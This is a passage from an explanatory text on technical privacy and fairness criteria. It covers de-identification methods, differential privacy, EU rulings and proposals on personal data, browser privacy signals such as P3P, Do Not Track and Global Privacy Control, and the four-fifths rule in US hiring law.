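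The method's main weakness is that it doesn't account for combinations of details. A rare disease, a year of birth and a three-digit postcode may together fit only one person, even though the list permits each of them. The list can also remove too much. A researcher studying seasonal flu needs the month of each infection, which the list removes, but an expert might let the hospital keep it if the hospital made the ages less precise. However, HHS's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), the US health department's explanation of the rule, sets no figure for a "very small" risk, so two experts can reach different conclusions about the same file.

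Measured re-identification rates under Safe Harbor vary widely. Peter Kwok and Deborah Lafky (2011) tried to match the records of about 15,000 hospital patients with a commercial marketing database and correctly identified two, or 0.013%. Latanya Sweeney and colleagues (2017) worked with records from a small Californian study of household pollution and identified a quarter of the people they tried to match. Details about the participants' homes, which Safe Harbor's list of identifiers does not cover, helped narrow the search.

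Neither figure measures the risk of Safe Harbor in general, because the first attack used one marketing database against a large set of hospital records and the second concerned a few dozen households in known places. Safe Harbor treats both datasets alike, but a competent expert would probably have noticed the difference before release.

### k-anonymity

Sweeney also estimated that the combination of five-digit postcode, sex and full date of birth is unique for 87% of Americans. In 1998 she and Pierangela Samarati proposed k-anonymity to deal with such combinations. A table is k-anonymous if every row matches at least k − 1 others in the columns that an outsider might use to recognise someone. The publisher makes values less precise or deletes them to achieve this. For example, a woman's birth year of 1972 and postcode of 91015 might become 1970–1975 and 91010–91019.

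The following invented table is 3-anonymous:

| Postcode | Sex | Year of birth | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91010–91019 | F | 1970–1975 | Hepatitis C |
| 91010–91019 | F | 1970–1975 | Hepatitis C |
| 91010–91019 | F | 1970–1975 | Hepatitis C |
| 91020–91029 | M | 1980–1985 | Asthma |
| 91020–91029 | M | 1980–1985 | Diabetes |
| 91020–91029 | M | 1980–1985 | Migraine |

Suppose a man knows that his neighbour, the woman from 91015, is in the table. He cannot tell which of the first three rows is hers, but he learns that she has hepatitis C because all three women have it.

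Two later refinements address this problem. A table has l-diversity if each group contains several different diagnoses, and t-closeness if the mix of diagnoses in each group resembles the mix in the whole table. A script can check all three properties by counting rows, which makes them convenient acceptance criteria. The publisher still has to guess which columns an outsider might know.

Two tables that each pass the test on their own can also reveal a patient's diagnosis when combined. For example, a patient who attended two hospitals might be in a group with hepatitis C, asthma and diabetes in one hospital's table, and in a group with hepatitis C, migraine and a fracture in the other's. Anyone who knows about both visits can guess that she has hepatitis C, because it is the only diagnosis in both groups.

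### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produces a result. A tester cannot establish it by inspecting the published figures. The procedure adds randomness, and the definition limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any result. Formally, a procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every two datasets x and x′ that differ in one person's record, and for every set S of possible results,

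> Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the closer the two probabilities have to be. At ε = 0 they are equal, so the result cannot depend on anyone's record and is useless. A common variant adds a very small number, δ, to the right-hand side to allow slight departures from the limit.

Randomised response, a survey technique from the 1960s, shows how this works. Suppose a company asks 1,000 employees whether they have used illegal drugs. Each employee privately spins a wheel that lands on "truth" with probability 3/4 and "lie" with probability 1/4, and answers accordingly. Someone who has used drugs answers "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who has not does so with probability 1/4. The first probability is three times the second, and the ratio is reversed for "no". So e^ε = 3, and ε = ln 3, or about 1.10.

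Having used drugs changes the probability of either answer by at most a factor of three. If the employer already thought there was a 10% chance that a particular employee had used drugs, a "yes" raises that to 25% (the odds go from 1:9 to 3:9). The employee can always say that the spin of the wheel required them to lie.

The company can still estimate how many employees have used drugs. If a share p of them have, the expected share of "yes" answers is 3/4 × p + 1/4 × (1 − p), which equals 1/4 + p/2. With 350 "yes" answers out of 1,000, the estimate for p is 2 × (0.35 − 0.25), or 20%. Because of the random lies, the estimated number of drug users is typically off by about 27 people.

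The guarantee covers only what an employee's own answer adds to the results. If the survey suggests that nearly everyone on the night shift uses drugs, the employer may draw conclusions about a night worker who refused to take part. Differential privacy does not prevent this, because the results would have been much the same whatever that worker did.

Unlike k-anonymity, differential privacy has a simple rule for repeated releases, which is that their epsilons add up. If the company asks the same question twice and the employees spin the wheel again, two "yes" answers can be nine times as likely under one true answer as under the other, and the total epsilon is about 2.20. A company can set a limit on the total in advance and stop asking when it reaches that limit.

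### Choosing epsilon

The definition does not tell the company which epsilon to choose. For the same survey of 1,000 employees, different wheels would give these results:

| Chance of a truthful answer | Epsilon | Employer's belief after a "yes", starting from 10% | Typical error in the number of drug users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 10.4% | 790 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 14% | 77 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 25% | 27 |
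| 99% | 4.60 | 92% | 3 |

The first row protects employees almost perfectly but gives the company a useless estimate. The last row gives an accurate estimate but little protection to an employee who answers "yes". Every number in the table can be calculated, but choosing a row is a value judgement that depends on what employees could lose and what the company will do with the estimate. For a question about the canteen menu, the last row would be fine. Neither HIPAA nor the GDPR mentions epsilon, so someone has to make this judgement whenever an organisation uses the method.

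For the 2020 figures used to draw electoral districts, the US Census Bureau set a total epsilon of 19.61. It had used 12.2 in test data a few months earlier and raised the value after data users asked for more accuracy. At 19.61, e^ε is more than 300 million, so the formal limit alone guarantees residents very little privacy. That limit describes the worst case across all the published tables, and a real attacker may learn far less. Still, a resident who is told that the census "uses differential privacy" learns little about their protection without knowing epsilon.

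### Singling out under the GDPR

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. Under recital 26, deciding whether someone is identifiable means taking into account all the means "reasonably likely to be used, such as singling out". A person can be singled out without a name. In one coded dataset of location records, four time-and-place points were enough to single out 95% of the people.

Before the GDPR took effect, an advisory body of EU privacy regulators, the Article 29 Working Party, assessed common anonymisation techniques. It concluded that singling out is no longer a risk with k-anonymity, but only that it "may not" be a risk with differential privacy. Cohen and Nissim (2019), in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, tested these conclusions mathematically and came close to reversing them. (Nissim is also one of the inventors of differential privacy.)

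In this model, an attacker sees the published result and writes a description. The attacker isolates someone if the description fits exactly one row of the original data. This can also happen by luck. If the data covers 365 people chosen at random and the attacker guesses "born on 15 March", the chance that the guess fits exactly one of them is 365 × 1/365 × (364/365)^364, or about 37%, even if the attacker has seen no data.

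Cohen and Nissim therefore compare the attacker's success rate with the rate expected by chance for an equally specific description. They give the example of a Dutch-speaking vegan concert pianist born on 15 March. Hardly any group of 365 people would contain exactly one such person, so an attacker who can isolate someone with a description this specific even 10% of the time must have learned something from the release. A method is secure under their definition if no attacker can do significantly better than chance.

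Cohen and Nissim proved that differentially private methods meet this definition if epsilon is bounded and δ is negligible. Methods for k-anonymity generally do not, because an attacker can start from the published description of a group of k people and add a condition that about one person in k satisfies. For the three women in the table above, the condition could be "born between January and April". The chance that exactly one of them fits is 3 × 1/3 × (2/3)², or about 44%.

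With only three columns, this isn't a failure under the definition, because the full description also fits plenty of women who are not in the table. In a table with dozens of columns, a group's description can be so specific that it fits almost nobody else, and the attack then counts as a failure. Methods that sort the rows and label each group with its first and last row are even worse, because each label consists of two people's records. Cohen and Nissim found that l-diversity and t-closeness fail in the same way as k-anonymity.

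The legal argument is that a method claiming to anonymise any personal data must at least prevent this kind of attack. Cohen and Nissim acknowledge that a method that passes may still let an attacker link records or infer a diagnosis. Their model also assumes that each row is drawn independently, which is untrue of a dataset that contains families. Repeated releases are another weakness, because exact counts that are each secure under the definition can together single someone out if a publisher releases enough of them.

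They also accept that other mathematicians could formalise the recital differently, and that someone might treat the Working Party's view of k-anonymity as authoritative. They reply that, as far as they know, the Working Party did no mathematical analysis to support its view. This is a good reason for regulators to reconsider the general claim about k-anonymity, but it does not make every k-anonymous file personal data. Under the GDPR, that depends on which means of identification someone is reasonably likely to use, so a regulator would still have to look at the particular file, the cost of an attack and who could attempt one.

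### What an evaluator has to check

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (NIST SP 800-226; Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) helps organisations assess claims about differential privacy. NIST gives the example of a software vendor who may promise that nobody can re-identify a person in a database because the software uses differential privacy. The guidelines arrange the points to check in a pyramid, in which each level depends on the ones below it.

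At the top are epsilon and the "unit of privacy", which is whatever the guarantee protects, such as a person or a single event. Suppose the maker of a running app promises an epsilon of 0.1 for each run. A runner who goes out 200 times a year then has a total epsilon of up to 20 for the year, but the company could truthfully advertise 0.1. An evaluator should therefore ask for the unit along with the epsilon.

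Further down, the evaluator checks whether the algorithm and its implementation are correct, and whether the results are accurate enough and free of bias. The random noise can badly distort the figures for a small ethnic group while barely affecting those for the majority. A correct formula can also fail in software, because computers round numbers and the pattern of rounding may reveal the original value. At the base, the evaluator checks who holds the raw data, how they collected it and who can access it, because a low epsilon for the published statistics does not protect people whose raw answers sit on an open server.

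ISO/IEC 27559, an international standard from 2022, covers de-identification in general and does not depend on one technique. It takes an evaluator through roughly four stages:

1. Assess the context. Who will receive the data, what else do they know, and might they try to identify someone deliberately, by accident or after a leak?
2. Assess the data. Which columns could help to identify someone, and what attacks would use them?
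3. Estimate how identifiable people are, compare the result with a chosen threshold, and alter the data or tighten access if the risk is too high.
4. Manage the data before and after release, and repeat the assessment when circumstances change.

The first stage lets a hospital justify giving three researchers in a locked room a more detailed file than it would post on a public website, a distinction Safe Harbor doesn't make. A hospital could also use ISO/IEC 27559 to assess the release as a whole and SP 800-226 to check any claim about differential privacy within it. But neither document sets an acceptable level of risk for every dataset, so an evaluator also has to ask who chose the threshold and why.

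### Who must be able to identify the person

The GDPR's definition of personal data does not specify who must be able to identify the person. The EU's highest court addressed this question in a case that arose from the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU authority for failing banks, had asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It passed 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each marked with a random code instead of a name. Only the SRB could connect the codes to people.

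Some commenters complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed. The SRB replied that the comments were not personal data in Deloitte's hands.

In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that coded data need not be personal data in every case and for everyone. The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which had the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, provided that it could not undo the coding or identify the commenters in some other way, such as by cross-checking with other information. A risk of identification does not count if it is insignificant in practice, for example because identification would take disproportionate time, money and work.

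If Deloitte passed the comments to a company that could reasonably identify the authors, the comments would become personal data for that transfer and for whatever the company then did with them.

The SRB nevertheless lost on its duty to inform people. The Court of Justice of the EU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), explains that this duty applies when an organisation collects the data, so it depends on whether that organisation can identify people. The SRB should have mentioned Deloitte when it collected the comments, whether or not Deloitte could later identify who wrote them. The Court set aside the lower court's judgment, which had favoured the SRB, and sent the case back. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the Court interprets that regulation's definitions the same way as the GDPR's.

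Engineers often cannot determine a dataset's legal status by testing the dataset alone. The same file may be personal data for a hospital and anonymous for a university, so the test report has to name the recipient and describe what other information the recipient can obtain. Differential privacy is less sensitive to this problem because its guarantee holds whatever else the recipient knows.

The EDPB takes a similar recipient-specific approach in its draft guidelines on anonymisation, which were open for comment until 30 October 2026. *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) points out how difficult this approach is to apply to genomes. A research institute may refuse to give its data to patients' relatives, but a recipient could still use a relative's DNA obtained elsewhere to identify a patient.

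The EDPB is also wary of assuming that anonymisation measures that work in one case will work in others. In May 2026 its chair warned that the measures proposed in European Commission plans to make Google share anonymised search data with competitors were specific to that case and might not be enough elsewhere (Talus, 2026).

### Proposals to change the definition

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR so that whether data are personal depends on who holds them. Under its amendment to Article 4(1), information would not be personal data for an organisation merely because someone else could identify the person. A new Article 41a would have let the Commission set criteria for when coded data stop being personal for certain organisations, which would have brought the legal definition much closer to a technical specification.

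The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the new definition. The head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Read alone, the amendment leaves out some of the Court's safeguards, particularly its reasoning about passing data on to someone who can identify people. Supporters could answer that the Court had already accepted the basic idea and that companies need it written into the law.

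The member states sided with the critics in October 2026, when the Council agreed to keep the current definition and add wording to clarify pseudonymisation and when a person is identifiable, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) had criticised an earlier compromise for leaving most of the reform to recitals and EDPB guidance, which do not bind companies as a legal article does.

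The European Parliament had not settled its position by late October, and negotiations with the Council cannot start until it does. *Ranking* (2026) describes the campaign group noyb's analysis of more than 1,000 amendments that members had tabled to the GDPR and the EU's rules on electronic privacy. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) reported that the camps in Parliament were still far apart. A hospital releasing data in the meantime must apply the existing definition and the Court's ruling, and assess each recipient separately.

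## Privacy choices as machine-readable signals

Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object to the use of their data for direct marketing. Online, they may do so "by automated means using technical specifications", an option that depends on someone specifying the message. California lets residents tell a business to stop selling their personal information. Few people would write to every website they visit, but a browser can send the same request each time it loads a page.

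Suppose a Californian does not want an online shoe shop to sell data about her. The request goes through four steps:

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | She switches on a privacy setting in her browser | The browser maker has made the choice for her |
| Signal | The browser sends a short code with each request for a page | Her phone or an app does not send it |
| Duty | The shop reads the code and stops passing her data to advertisers | Nobody has settled what the code requires, or the shop ignores it |
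| Proof | The shop records the opt-out, and a tester checks what data still leave the page | The record is wrong, or the shop passes on data between servers, out of the tester's sight |

Engineers have found the signal itself fairly easy, but the other steps have caused most of the problems in three attempts associated with W3C, the web's main standards body.

### P3P

Under the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a website sent the browser a description of its privacy practices in a standard format, and the browser compared them with the user's preferences. W3C issued the final version in April 2002, according to slides by Cranor, who chaired the group that wrote it.

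A website could also send a "compact policy", a string of short codes about its cookies. For example, `NOI` meant the site collected no data that identified people. Microsoft's Internet Explorer 6 used these codes to decide which cookies to block. By default, it blocked cookies from third parties, such as advertisers, that sent no compact policy. This gave companies a reason to send a policy that the browser would accept, even if it was false.

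One proposed trick was for a site to send an acceptable policy plus an extra code that disowned the policy, knowing the browser would ignore the code. On a W3C mailing list, Cranor (2002) called this a clear violation of the specification, under which unknown codes do not change a policy's meaning. The site would still be making a statement about its practices, and many people expected the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to consider it deceptive.

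In *Token Attempt* (2010), Leon, Cranor and colleagues automatically checked compact policies for invalid codes and contradictions. They found errors on 11,176 of 33,139 websites, or about a third, according to IGERT's *Errors in privacy policies*. Some were typos, but thousands of sites used the same invalid policies, which people had recommended as a way around Internet Explorer's cookie blocking. Nearly all the invalid policies got the sites' cookies past the browser's default settings.

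The program could not detect false policies that were well-formed, so more than a third of sites may have had inaccurate policies. Leon and colleagues concluded that users could not rely on the codes unless regulators acted against companies that sent false ones. Microsoft later dropped P3P from its browsers, and W3C declared the standard obsolete in 2018.

### Do Not Track

Do Not Track, which researchers devised in 2009, was much simpler. The browser added `DNT: 1` to its requests to show that the user did not want to be tracked. The major browsers soon offered the setting, and in 2011 W3C set up a working group of browser makers, advertising companies and privacy advocates to standardise it. Cranor (2013), in *Necessary But Not Sufficient*, wrote that the discussion of such proposals reminded her of the debates of the 1990s.

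The group could specify the signal but struggled to agree on what a website should do when it received it. Many advertising companies were willing to stop choosing adverts based on a person's browsing history, but wanted to keep collecting data to measure audiences and detect fraud. Privacy advocates wanted most of the collection to stop. If someone with the setting on read a news article, an advertising network might keep a record of the visit under the companies' approach but not under the advocates'.

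In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would turn Do Not Track on by default. The group's draft required the signal to reflect the user's own choice, so advertisers argued that they could ignore the default signal. Roy Fielding, one of the draft's editors, wrote a change to the widely used Apache web server that discarded the signal from Internet Explorer 10. Defenders of the default could answer that people who never open their settings have not chosen to be tracked either. The default also raised the cost of complying voluntarily, because a popular browser would send the signal for many more people than would turn it on themselves.

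The main advertising alliance left the group in 2013. The remaining members defined tracking as collecting data about a person's activity across multiple contexts and keeping, using or sharing the data outside the context where the activity occurred. They also specified codes that a site could send in reply, including one to indicate that it was disregarding the request. But few companies adopted the system, and W3C closed the group in January 2019 without a finished standard.

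A 2013 California law required websites to disclose how they responded to Do Not Track, but they could comply by stating that they ignored it.

### Global Privacy Control

Global Privacy Control (GPC) appeared in 2020 outside W3C's formal standards process, and W3C's Privacy Working Group took it up in 2024. *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm through the Privacy Sandbox* (2025) credits the proposal to Ashkan Soltani and Sebastian Zimmeck, working with newspapers, browser makers and privacy organisations.

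With the setting on, the browser adds this line to its requests:

> `Sec-GPC: 1`

When the Global Privacy Control (GPC) setting is off, the browser leaves the GPC header out of its requests, so there is no code for consent. Scripts on the page can read the same setting. A website can also publish a small file, `gpc.json`, to declare that it honours the signal.

GPC's designers could rely on California's right to opt out of the sale of personal information, so they did not have to define tracking. The law counts exchanging data for something other than money as a sale, and voters extended the right to cover sharing data for advertising based on activity across websites. Since 2020, state regulations have required businesses that sell data to treat a browser signal as a valid opt-out. Under later regulations, the opt-out covers the browser or device, any profile connected with it and, if the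 business knows who the consumer is, the consumer. So if the woman in the example logs in to the shoe shop on her laptop, the shop must also apply her choice to her account.

California also avoided another dispute over defaults. Its attorney general dropped a draft rule against pre-selected settings and accepted that people can express a choice by picking a privacy-focused browser. Browsers such as Brave and DuckDuckGo send the signal by default. Colorado is stricter and does not accept default signals from browsers pre-installed on a device.

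The first major test involved the cosmetics retailer Sephora. In 2021 the attorney general checked how large retailers' websites responded to GPC and found that Sephora's did not process the signal. Sephora had let other companies collect customers' data in return for analytics and advertising services, which the attorney general considered a sale. In 2022 the company agreed to pay $1.2 million, honour the signal and report on its compliance. It did not admit wrongdoing, and because it settled, no court ruled on whether the exchange was a sale.

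Since January 2026, California has also required businesses to show visitors whether they have processed the signal, for example with the words "Opt-Out Request Honored". This makes it easier to spot a site that ignores the signal, but the message is still the company's own claim.

Another weakness was that users of Chrome, Safari and Edge needed an extension to send the signal. A law signed in October 2025 requires browser makers to offer an easily found opt-out setting from 1 January 2027. It does not require them to switch the setting on, and it protects them from liability if a website ignores the signal. *The Need for a (Research) Sandstorm* counts four states where businesses had to respect GPC as of November 2025: California, Colorado, Connecticut and New Jersey. Several others have more general laws on opt-out signals.

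### How many websites comply

Researchers can visit a site with Global Privacy Control (GPC) off, visit it again with GPC on, and compare the results. Many websites stored the user's choice in a "US Privacy string", a four-character code from the advertising industry. In `1YNN`, the third character means that the user has not opted out of the sale of their data. After a GPC signal, the string should change to `1YYN`.

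Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used such records in a crawl of more than 11,000 websites. In late 2023 and 2024, fewer than half of the sites with usable records registered the opt-out in all of those records. These measurements came after the Sephora settlement, so a legal duty and a well-known penalty had not produced general compliance.

A recorded opt-out does not prove that a site honored the signal. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023), which followed 25,000 websites for a year, found that some recorded an opt-out whether or not they received the signal, because they claimed never to sell data. A site could also change its record in response to the signal and still send data to advertisers, so a thorough test has to examine the traffic too.

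Few sites declared support for GPC. In the same study, the number with a `gpc.json` file rose from 18 in November 2022 to 56, then levelled off. The file is optional, so a site without one may still comply. By November 2023, 1,350 sites had privacy policies that mentioned GPC or used related wording.

Researchers also have to work out which websites must comply, since California's law exempts many small businesses. *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time* (2024), a study of opt-out links, combined several data sources to estimate which sites the law was likely to cover. A regulator can determine this more reliably than an outsider because it can demand a company's revenue figures and contracts.

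Recent tests also have to read the industry's newer format, the Global Privacy Platform, which holds choices under several privacy laws in one string. *One String to Rule Them All* (2026) measures consent under this format.

### The proposed Article 88b

The European Commission proposed a similar duty in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, the package that would also have changed the definition of personal data. A new Article 88b of the GDPR would have required websites to let people give consent, refuse it and object to direct marketing through machine-readable signals, and to respect those choices. Media services would have been exempt. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), large browser makers would have had to offer the signals after four years.

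The Commission would have requested standards for interpreting the signals. Websites that followed a cited standard would have had a presumption of conformity.

The member states rejected the idea. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that the Council removed Article 88b from its text of 18 June 2026 after intense lobbying, in which Google played a central role. The position the Council agreed on 21 October also leaves it out (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Instead, the Council wants more exemptions from cookie consent, one-click refusal, and a four-month wait before a site can ask again. Parliament could still try to restore the article when it settles its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027 (2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*).

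The proposal exempted publishers, but European media associations considered the exemption insufficient to keep the sector viable, according to Agence Europe. One likely reason is that a newspaper's advertising partners are not media services, so they might have had to obey a signal that the newspaper could ignore.

Google, which makes a browser and sells advertising, wanted the article deleted. It called the approach a "proven-failed architecture" in a passage quoted in Heer's *E.U. Privacy Organizations Launch Initiative to Kill Cookie Consent Banners* (2026). That description fits P3P and Do Not Track, but neither came with an enforced duty to respect users' choices. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, warned in its position paper *Grounding simplified EU digital rules in operational reality and legal certainty* (2026) that browser-based consent could add complexity. Rudl reports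 that Germany and France feared harm to the European economy.

The EU's data protection authorities supported the aim, arguing that technical means could simplify compliance and make people's choices effective (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) called the signals one of the few parts of the package that would simplify matters for consumers. In September, 19 groups asked the EU to keep the proposal, according to Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies*.

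In its guide *Privacy signals* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi called for a stronger version that also covered withdrawing consent and bound everyone involved in tracking. It opposed waiting years for technical standards. But skipping that work entirely is risky, as Do Not Track showed when companies received a signal with no agreed meaning. Legislators could reduce the delay by defining the duty themselves and leaving only the message format to a standards body, much as California did.

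### Whether legal force made the difference

EDRi attributes the failure of Do Not Track to its lack of legal force. Comparing it with Global Privacy Control (GPC) supports this explanation. The two signals are technically almost identical, but California could penalise Sephora for ignoring GPC and not for ignoring Do Not Track.

Legal backing has not always been enough to make a privacy signal work. A false P3P compact policy could expose a company to a claim of deception, yet thousands of sites sent invalid ones. The threat had little effect without enforcement. In Europe, the GDPR has allowed automated objections since 2018, but no signal has come into general use. In 2023 a Berlin court held, in a case against LinkedIn, that Do Not Track could be a valid objection. By then W3C had abandoned the standard, and browser makers were starting to remove the setting.

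GPC also had a narrower task. Its designers could borrow the meaning of "sale" from a statute, while the Do Not Track group had to negotiate a definition with companies that stood to lose money from it. A signal that works against the recipient's interests therefore seems to need legal force, a settled meaning, and a regulator that tests websites. Even with all three, GPC has achieved only partial compliance.

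A browser or phone maker can sometimes enforce a user's privacy choice itself instead of relying on the recipient to honour it. Safari blocks third-party cookies, and an iPhone withholds its advertising identifier from an app if the user refuses tracking. This works without a law requiring advertisers to cooperate, although they may look for another way to recognise the user. Blocking also can't stop a shop from selling its own customer records.

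### Whether a signal can carry consent

Global Privacy Control (GPC) only has to express a refusal. In California, a business may generally sell an adult's data until the person objects, so the signal means the business must stop selling it. In the EU, a website that needs consent for tracking already may not track someone who has said nothing, so a refusal signal would mainly stop the website from asking again.

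Consent is harder to signal than refusal because the GDPR requires it to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Someone who ticks "allow personalised advertising" while setting up a browser does not know which companies will later rely on that choice or what they will do with the data. In a joint statement published by the Polish employers' confederation Lewiatan (2026), business chambers argued that signals may work for refusing consent across many sites, but that valid consent would be hard to obtain this way.

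This is a strong objection to a single switch for the whole web. EDRi replies that signals can distinguish between purposes, types of processing and contexts. *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 19 groups similarly want signals to bind each controller for each purpose. For example, a runner could let an app use her routes to suggest new ones but not share them with advertisers.

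To get consent through the browser, an app would first have to send it a machine-readable request with the company's name, the purpose of the data use and the recipients. The browser could show the request in a standard window and return the user's answer. Advanced Data Protection Control, a 2021 specification by noyb and researchers in Vienna, works roughly like this. It could make requests clearer and consent easier to withdraw, but the user would still have to answer new requests, so it would prevent fewer interruptions than a general refusal.

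It would also bring back the problem with P3P, because her consent would be only as informed as the company's description was accurate. A browser can check that the recipients field is filled in, but not whether the company has left out a data broker.

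## Fairness as a numerical threshold

US regulators have published a number for fairness in hiring, whereas HIPAA and the GDPR set no maximum for epsilon. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, and other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Software developers have often treated the Guidelines' best-known figure, 80%, as an acceptance criterion, although the Guidelines are government guidance and not a technical standard.

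### The four-fifths rule

The rule compares selection rates, meaning the share of each group's applicants whom the employer selects. Under the text published by the EEOC (1978), enforcement agencies generally regard a rate below four-fifths of the most selected group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", the Guidelines' term for disparate impact. The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, a set of official questions and answers, illustrates the calculation with these figures:

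| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| Black | 40 | 12 | 30% |

The impact ratio is 30% divided by 60%, or 0.5, so the agencies would normally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. If the number of white applicants selected had stayed the same, the employer would have had to select at least 20 of the 40 Black applicants to get above 0.8.

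Anyone with the four counts can do this calculation and get the same answer. The exceptions in the text are harder to automate. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A larger difference may not count if the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant, or if a recruitment drive has brought in unusual applicants from one group. The text covers only rates below and above four-fifths, so it is unclear how to treat a ratio of exactly 0.8.

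### How sample size misleads

The ratio takes no account of how many people applied. These invented results show the problem:

| Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule | Evidence of a real difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | Fails | Weak |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,200 of 10,000 | 0.84 | Passes | Overwhelming |
| 200 of 10,000 | 150 of 10,000 | 0.75 | Fails | Strong |

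If one job in the first row had gone to group B instead of group A, each group would have had four and the ratio would have been 1. Even if the employer picked eight of the 20 applicants by lottery, a gap at least this large would appear about 65% of the time.

The employer in the second row passes even though group B has 800 fewer successful applicants than group A. Chance is not a plausible explanation for this gap, which is more than eleven times its standard error (the typical size of a random fluctuation). The employer in the third row fails over a difference of 50 people, because both rates are so low that a gap of half a percentage point produces a low ratio.

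Statisticians took up the problem quickly. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* appeared in a management journal in 1979, a year after the Guidelines. The rule can raise a false alarm even when both groups have the same chance of selection. If there are ten applicants in each group and every applicant has a 50% chance of selection, the impact ratio will fall below 0.8 in about 56% of hiring rounds.

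The result also depends on whether one compares pass rates or failure rates. If 98% of men and 90% of women pass a background check, the impact ratio is 0.92, which looks close to parity. But 2% of men and 10% of women fail, so women are five times as likely to lose the job at this stage.

A drafter could replace the ratio with a test of statistical significance, but that test has the opposite weakness. With a million applicants in each group, the difference between selection rates of 50% and 49.8% is statistically significant, but few people would call it unfair. The Guidelines therefore also refer to practical significance, but set no figure for it.

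### An enforcement guide and the legal test

The four-fifths rule helps agencies decide which employers to examine, but it does not determine whether an employer has broken the law. The legal test comes from Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact claims under Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about a company that required a high school diploma and an intelligence test for jobs that needed neither. Congress added the doctrine to the statute in 1991.

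The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's legal advisers, sets out the three steps of a case. For software that ranks job applicants, they would go roughly like this:

1. The rejected applicant shows that the software causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the software is "job related" for the position and consistent with "business necessity".
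3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

An impact ratio of 0.5 helps the applicant only with the first step, and it may not be enough even there, because the recruiters who read the ranking could have caused the gap. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) writes that the central question about any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. That question belongs to the second step, and the ratio contains no information about it.

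The Guidelines address job requirements by normally requiring employers to validate any selection method that has an adverse impact. For example, an employer can show that people with higher test scores later perform better, or that a typing test reproduces an important part of a typist's work. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 essential items of documentation for the first kind of study and 19 for the second. The employer also has to look for alternatives with less adverse impact. The ratio therefore mostly determines whether an employer has to do this difficult work.

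The Supreme Court case *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) shows that the ratio and the law can diverge. In that case, 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 14% of all the white ones, so the process as a whole favoured Black candidates. Under the Guidelines, agencies would usually take no action against such an employer, because they look first at the "bottom line". But the Court allowed the Black candidates who had failed the test to sue over it.

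The other case, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), concerned promotion exams for firefighters in New Haven. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates and 37.5% of Black candidates passed, a ratio of 0.59. The city feared a lawsuit and discarded the results. The Court held that discarding them was itself discrimination, because a large statistical gap alone did not give the city a strong basis for believing it would lose such a lawsuit.

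### The rule in software

*The Four-Fifths Rule Is Not Disparate Impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) traces how computer scientists took the rule out of this setting. Researchers turned it into a "disparate impact metric", which developers built into popular software for checking AI systems. IBM's toolkit AI Fairness 360, for instance, has a function called `disparate_impact` that divides one group's rate of favourable outcomes by another's. An engineer who sees a result of 0.85 may conclude that the system has no disparate impact, although the function does not account for business necessity, alternatives or the number of applicants.

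Watkins and colleagues also object to using the threshold in fields where it has no legal role. The 80% figure comes from US guidance on selecting employees. A developer of medical software in Spain has no legal reason to use it, but the toolkit will still calculate the ratio.

The EEOC had warned employers about a similar mistake in its 2023 guidance on algorithmic hiring tools. It called the four-fifths rule a rule of thumb and advised employers to ask vendors whether they had relied on the rule or on statistical significance. The agency removed its AI guidance from its website in January 2025.

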